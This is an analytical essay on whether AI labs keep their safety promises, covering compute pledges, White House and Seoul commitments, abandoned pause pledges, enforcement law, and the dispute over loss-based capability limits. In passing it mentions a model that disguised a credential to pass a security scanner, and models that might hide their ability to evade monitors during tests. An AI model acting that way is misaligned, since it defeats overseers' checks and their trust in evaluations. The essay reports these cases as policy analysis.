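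The available evidence does not settle whether OpenAI broke the promise. Kahn's sources gave no figure for what the team received, so their account proves a breach only if the team was due the full 20% from the start. OpenAI could argue that other teams' alignment work counts too, and that it has until July 2027. Still, it is hard to see why a company that meant to keep the pledge on any of these readings would routinely refuse the team's requests and then close the team. OpenAI also benefited from the pledge immediately, because it used the announcement to recruit researchers. It could settle the question by publishing how much computing it has used for superintelligence alignment since July 2023.

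### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on the commitments' wording. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole group discussed the rest. The group used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and gave a zero wherever it found no adequate evidence.

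The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple got four, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

A company could have kept a commitment and still scored zero, because the scores depended on public evidence and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. This matters most for weight security, where a company could have guarded its weights well without disclosing how. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but 17% fits the company scores it describes.) Wang and colleagues concede that complete openness about security could weaken it, but reply that at least one company had published evidence for every question on the subject, so the others could probably say more.

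A missing document is much better evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to report publicly. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since customers want to know what a product can do. Fifteen reported uses for which their models were unsuitable. But even OpenAI lost points for not adequately reporting its models' limitations and appropriate uses.

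Some scores were too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that produced either, so they passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

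Outsiders sometimes learn little about how a promise was kept, even when success is reported, as with the promise to share information about risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed to tell one another about threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared.

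The audit also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices suited the commitments better. They would have needed scores from before July 2023 to measure the effect of signing.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how they would assess and manage severe risks. This is one of the easiest promises to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one.

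The Future of Life Institute checked nine companies, seven of which had signed. By 3 June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. The Chinese company Z.ai and the French company Mistral had not, two years after promising to. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published frameworks either, but they had never signed.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the institute's index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it is a poor reason to have no framework. A company can't recall weights once it has published them, so its checks before release matter more.

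A company can keep a promise to publish a framework even if the framework is lax or becomes weaker. The institute's reviewers found that the frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, that OpenAI's leaders could override its internal safety advisers, and that nobody at xAI had clear authority to act when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic removed the automatic pause from its framework and still kept its Seoul promise to have one.

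In its current framework, Meta promised to publish another document, a specification of how it intends its models to behave, including whether they should accept being shut down. By June 2026, about two months after launching Muse Spark, it had not published one for that model. That is too soon to call the promise broken, but Meta also promised to report how well its models follow the specification, and nobody can check this until Meta publishes the specification.

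Outside checking depends on a few small groups. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the frameworks and gave the institute its evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman ran two other trackers of labs' safety work and claims, which he last updated in September 2025.

### What the safety index measures

The institute also grades the companies' safety practices as a whole. Its winter 2025 edition used 35 indicators, and the grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to D- for Alibaba Cloud, The American Bazaar reported. In summer 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic again got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

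The experts worked from public documents, news reports and a survey that five companies answered. They had no fixed rule for missing information. In the governance category, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there, but all three companies got an F. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

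These grades are a poor measure of whether companies keep promises. DeepSeek could get a failing grade without breaking a promise, and companies get credit for things they never promised, such as answering the institute's survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions, but the institute had added indicators on military use and serious incidents, so the drop doesn't prove that OpenAI became less careful.

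Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. That could make the grades harsher overall, but it is less likely to explain xAI's F, because Musk was an early supporter of the institute.

### Promises to hold back a model

In its index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, said in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had made such pauses depend on what their competitors did, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely".

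A lab that withdraws a promise before it has to act on it has not broken it in the narrow sense. All four labs could therefore have a clean record if an auditor counted only breaches, but they would score zero out of four if the auditor counted surviving promises. The second count is more informative because a promise to pause gives little assurance if the lab can cancel it just before pausing becomes expensive.

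Labs held back some models in 2026, but not always by choice. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), and the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models. These delays may have made the public safer, but they don't show that labs keep their own promises.

Anthropic kept one promise of restraint under pressure when it gave up a Pentagon contract over its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But those limits are hard to check, because a company that doesn't know how a customer used its model can't show that the customer stayed within them. Reporters have linked Claude to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 girls. Krishan reports that Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that even its use in such a strike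 would not violate Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision.

### Are there enough cases to compare?

| Kind of promise | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | Report what models can do (White House) | 16 of 16 companies did |
| Publish a document | Safety framework (Seoul) | 5 of the 7 signatories in the index did |
| Protect something | Secure unreleased weights (White House) | Public evidence for 8 of 48 answers |
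| Spend a resource | 20% of secured computing for superalignment | Not met, according to inside sources |
| Hold back a model | Pause near danger thresholds | 4 of 4 labs weakened or withdrew it |

Companies kept promises to publish more often than promises to hold back. This would fit companies keeping the promises that are least burdensome, since a framework takes a few people's time, whereas a pause can make a lab lose its place at the frontier. The difference is also partly due to auditors' reliance on public documents. They can easily confirm that a company published something but may miss what it did in private.

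The samples are small. Seven Seoul signatories promised to publish and four labs promised to pause, and five of these eleven promises survived, all of them promises to publish. If the kind of promise made no difference, this would happen about once in 22 times. That would be fairly strong evidence if the promises were independent, but the same four labs appear in both groups and labs often copy one another. A promise to pause is also harder to keep, because a company has to keep it for as long as the race lasts, while it can keep a promise to publish by publishing once.

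One disputed case can't support a general conclusion about whether labs keep promises to spend. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment could provide a second case, if the Foundation reports what it spends and when.

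## What makes a lab's commitment credible

Labs have weakened their promises to hold back a model partly because holding back is expensive. A promise to stop is also weak because the lab gets most of the benefit as soon as it makes the promise, while most of the expense comes later, when it has to keep it.

### Why a sincere lab may not stop

Economists often explain this weakness with the example of a flood plain. A government that wants people to build elsewhere announces that it will never help anyone whose house floods. If everyone believed this, nobody would build there, and the government would never have to turn a victim away. But once people have built there and the water is rising, helping them is the better policy. People expect this, so they build. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes the general problem, which economists call time inconsistency.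 A plan that is best when a government makes it may no longer be best when the government has to carry it out.

A commitment can lack credibility even when no one is acting in bad faith. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that no theory is needed to explain complaints about a greedy despot, and that Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because it held even where people's goals did not conflict.

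A lab that promises to stop if a model proves dangerous is in much the same position as that government. The promise immediately helps the lab attract researchers and reassure lawmakers. Suppose a test two years later shows that the next model is dangerous. The researchers have already joined, and stopping would mean losing customers and perhaps the lab's place at the frontier. Even leaders who care only about safety may decide to continue if they think a careless rival is a few months behind. Anthropic gave essentially this reason when it dropped its automatic pause in February 2026.

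In this account the leaders' values never change, whereas in the erosion account money slowly weakens them. If this account is right, evidence of the founders' sincerity is less reassuring than it first appears.

Reputation gives a lab a reason to keep its promises, since breaking one will make it harder to get anything in return for the next. But this matters less to leaders who expect AGI within a few years, because they may not expect to need many more promises.

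### Binding oneself, in either direction

The obvious remedy is for the lab to give up the option of continuing before it is tempted to use it. The economist Thomas Schelling had this idea in graduate school, and in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* he quotes his later summary that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire knows that the army will have to fight.

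Labs could use the same tactic to reassure a rival. Suppose two labs would both like to stop at some danger threshold, but neither wants to stop alone. If one gave an outside body the power to switch off its training chips, the other could stop with much less fear of being overtaken. None of the promises described above comes close to this.

Labs have bound themselves more firmly to growth than to pausing. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Suppliers can generally sue a customer that doesn't pay, but nobody could have sued Anthropic for dropping its pledge to pause. Contracts of that size make it more expensive for a lab to stop, whatever it has told the public.

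### Talk, signals and constraints

A statement is "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. It can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. For example, two labs that warn each other about a security hole have little reason to lie. A promise to stop is different, because a lab that doesn't intend to stop also benefits if people believe it will. When Altman and Brockman wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, they may well have meant it, but any lab could publish the same sentence without meaning it.

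A costly signal is an action that a lab would be much less likely to take if its promise were false. Stopping a training run is one example, and disclosure can be a smaller one. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki published figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text, and admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thanks OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage. But a signal is evidence only about the lab at the time it sends it, so a lab that stops a training run in September may still decide not to stop one in March, when it has more to lose.

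A constraint is enforceable if someone outside the lab can stop the lab from breaking it or penalize the lab for doing so. The lab's character then matters much less, because the commitment still binds the lab if it changes its mind or gets a new chief executive. Labs rarely volunteer for enforceable constraints for the same reason.

### A worked example with invented numbers

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much a reversal should lower our opinion of a lab, if we know how often good and bad labs would reverse. Nobody has measured those rates, so the numbers here are made up.

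In this example, a lab is principled if it gives real weight to safety when doing so sets back its other goals, and opportunistic if it doesn't. We assume a 60% chance that a lab is principled. We also assume that principled labs reverse a given promise 40% of the time, because circumstances do change, and opportunistic labs 90% of the time. Among 100 such labs, 24 of the 60 principled ones and 36 of the 40 opportunistic ones would reverse. Since 24 of the 60 labs that reverse are principled, a reversal lowers the chance that a lab is principled from 60% to 40%.

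Suppose the lab instead makes a change that requires a sacrifice, one that 30% of principled labs and 5% of opportunistic labs would make. Then 18 of 60 principled labs and 2 of 40 opportunistic ones would make it, so the chance that the lab is principled rises from 60% to 90%.

| What we see (all rates invented) | Principled labs that do it | Opportunistic labs that do it | Chance the lab is principled |
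|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 60% |
| One reversal | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| One costly change | 30% | 5% | 90% |
| Both, if independent | 12% | 4.5% | 80% |

The costly change is strong evidence of sincerity only because opportunistic labs hardly ever make it. If public pressure led 25% of them to make the same change, it would raise the chance that a lab is sincere only to 64%. The timing of Anthropic's training delay therefore matters, since it came just after the company's record share sale and after OpenAI had already paused.

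Several reversals by one lab are weaker evidence than they look. If we treated three reversals as independent, the chance that the lab in this example is principled would fall from 60% to about 12%. But OpenAI's capped-profit company, its sale of access to GPT-3 and its exclusive licence to Microsoft all followed to some extent from one decision to raise a lot of capital. After such a decision, even a principled lab will probably take the later steps. Suppose that after a first reversal, principled labs make each further reversal 80% of the time and opportunistic labs 95%. Three reversals would then leave the chance at about 32% rather than 12%. If the first reversal made the others inevitable for both types, the chance would stay at 40%, its level after the first reversal.

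The example also shows how little we gain by learning that a lab is principled. If we are 60% confident that it is, the chance that it reverses its next promise is 60%. At 90% confidence the chance is 45%, and at certainty it is 40%. Finding better people won't get the chance much below that, so we have to make promises harder to reverse.

### When a lab ought to change its mind

A promise that nobody can ever revise would also be dangerous. If OpenAI had irrevocably committed in 2015 to publishing the weights of every model, it would now have to publish the model that disguised an access credential to get past a security scanner. The founders could not have foreseen that model, and the labs' defenders are right that a good promise has to allow for such surprises.

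But a binding commitment can still allow for changing circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that requires the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from one that sets out different responses to different circumstances. Both kinds of rule constrain the government in advance. A lab could likewise commit to a procedure for changing its promises.

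A credible procedure for revising a commitment would need at least four parts. The lab should say in advance what evidence would change its mind, because afterwards it can find a reason for almost any change. It should give notice before the change takes effect, while people can still respond. It should explain its reasons, including the commercial ones. And someone outside the lab should have the standing to object and at least delay the change, because notice is of little use to people who can't act on it. A lab should be able to tighten a safeguard overnight but loosen it only after notice.

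By this standard, Anthropic handled the end of its pause better than OpenAI handled its promise to step aside for a safer project. Anthropic had given some warning in 2024 and published its reasons, but no outsider could have delayed the change. OpenAI gave no reason for dropping its promise. In the principles that omitted it, OpenAI wrote that it would err on the side of caution and relax constraints "with more evidence". This is sensible, but it rules out very little because OpenAI didn't say how much evidence it would need.

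### Who can enforce a promise, and how a lab can get out of it

| Means | Who can enforce it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's own charter or policy | Usually nobody outside the lab | The lab rewrites it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, who can elect and remove most directors | A large majority of shareholders can probably dissolve it |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | The attorney general, in court | The two sides amend it, or a court sets it aside |
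| Outside evaluators | Nobody directly, but they can report what they find | The lab narrows or ends their access |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general, through fines | Legislators repeal it, or Congress overrides it |
| The EU's code of practice | The European Commission, through the AI Act behind it | A lab withdraws from the code, but the Act still applies |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a self-imposed rule can now be illegal. A lab may still rewrite the rule. If the change is material, the lab must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to give advance notice. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

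The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is about an hour's revenue for Anthropic at the $9 billion a year it was on course to earn at the end of 2025. The EU's code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the Act behind it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. That is about 11 days' revenue, which is harder to treat as a business expense.

Laws can also fail to cover the models they are meant for. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used fewer. The law requires a framework from any developer that has trained at least one model above this threshold, but developers have to publish a report at launch only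 for models that exceed it.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and argues that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability would be enough on its own.

None of these means works well if outsiders can't find out what a lab is doing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) argued that labs should make claims that others can verify, and proposed outside audits and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. Such a measurement would have settled the dispute over OpenAI's 20% pledge. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how it divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic also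 plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who will check its safety practices and report incidents.

An early outside check shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its overall conclusions openly, but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers. This again mixes a safety reason with a commercial one, and readers can't judge the balance without seeing what was removed. But METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

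### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to AI's abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, quotes its two principles in a piece of the same title: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to "saying there are no limits".

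That judgment is too harsh on the idea, but it is fair to the text. Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The post is therefore still a non-binding statement, though OpenAI had backed it with some actions that required sacrifice, including its pause in September. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and acknowledged that OpenAI did not yet know how to design the mechanism. Three and a half years later, the post still did not explain how the limits would be enforced.

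Pachocki's version, published about a week earlier and excerpted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is better. Pachocki wants an industry standard that specifies a first limit and "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it", such as a new way to monitor AI once reading a model's written reasoning no longer works. This would give labs a condition for revision in advance, but it would leave open who decides whether the condition has been met. If the labs waiting to pass the limit decide for themselves, they will face the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. Zach Stein-Perlman commented that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that labs are unlikely to find a way soon.

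OpenAI's offer also depends on other labs. OpenAI says cautious labs need shared rules so they do not fall behind. A conditional promise can be credible, and it may be the only kind a lab in a race can realistically make. But each lab must then be able to check whether the others are keeping to the limit, so it matters how the limit is measured.

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Labs usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of about 41%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%, though he does not know what they will be.

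Companies split text into tokens differently, so their models' losses per token aren't directly comparable. Suppose two equally good models both have a loss of 1.2 per word. If one splits the average word into 1.2 tokens and the other into 1.5, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and a rule against going below 0.9 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would affect Anthropic first. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Davidmanheim thought that people acting in good faith would have explained themselves why a common rule had to be adjusted to be fair, rather than leaving it to others.

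### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. His best evidence, which Faisal reports, comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

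Labs could also evade the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. An opportunistic lab could then comply as easily as a principled one, so outsiders could not use compliance to tell them apart. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate cheating would be easy but thinks most other measures are even easier to game.

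Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections serve Anthropic's interests, because an unadjusted limit would affect it first. They are still good objections, because the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 doesn't depend on how anyone splits words, although the ability scores come from Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who competes with neither company, had also written that loss misses "at least half the picture".

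Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual danger than loss is, but harder for a rival to verify. A lab could get a low score by testing its model halfheartedly, and a model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that ability in a test. Kaplan therefore wants auditors inside the labs. The METR assessment suggests auditors could learn a great deal but might not be able to publish much of it.

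Kaplan's reply improves the measurement but doesn't add the missing limit or a penalty for crossing it. Either Anthropic or OpenAI could add both without waiting for the other. If one of them wrote a numerical limit into the framework that SB 53 requires, California could fine the company for crossing that limit. The company could still rewrite the framework, but it would have to publish its reasons.
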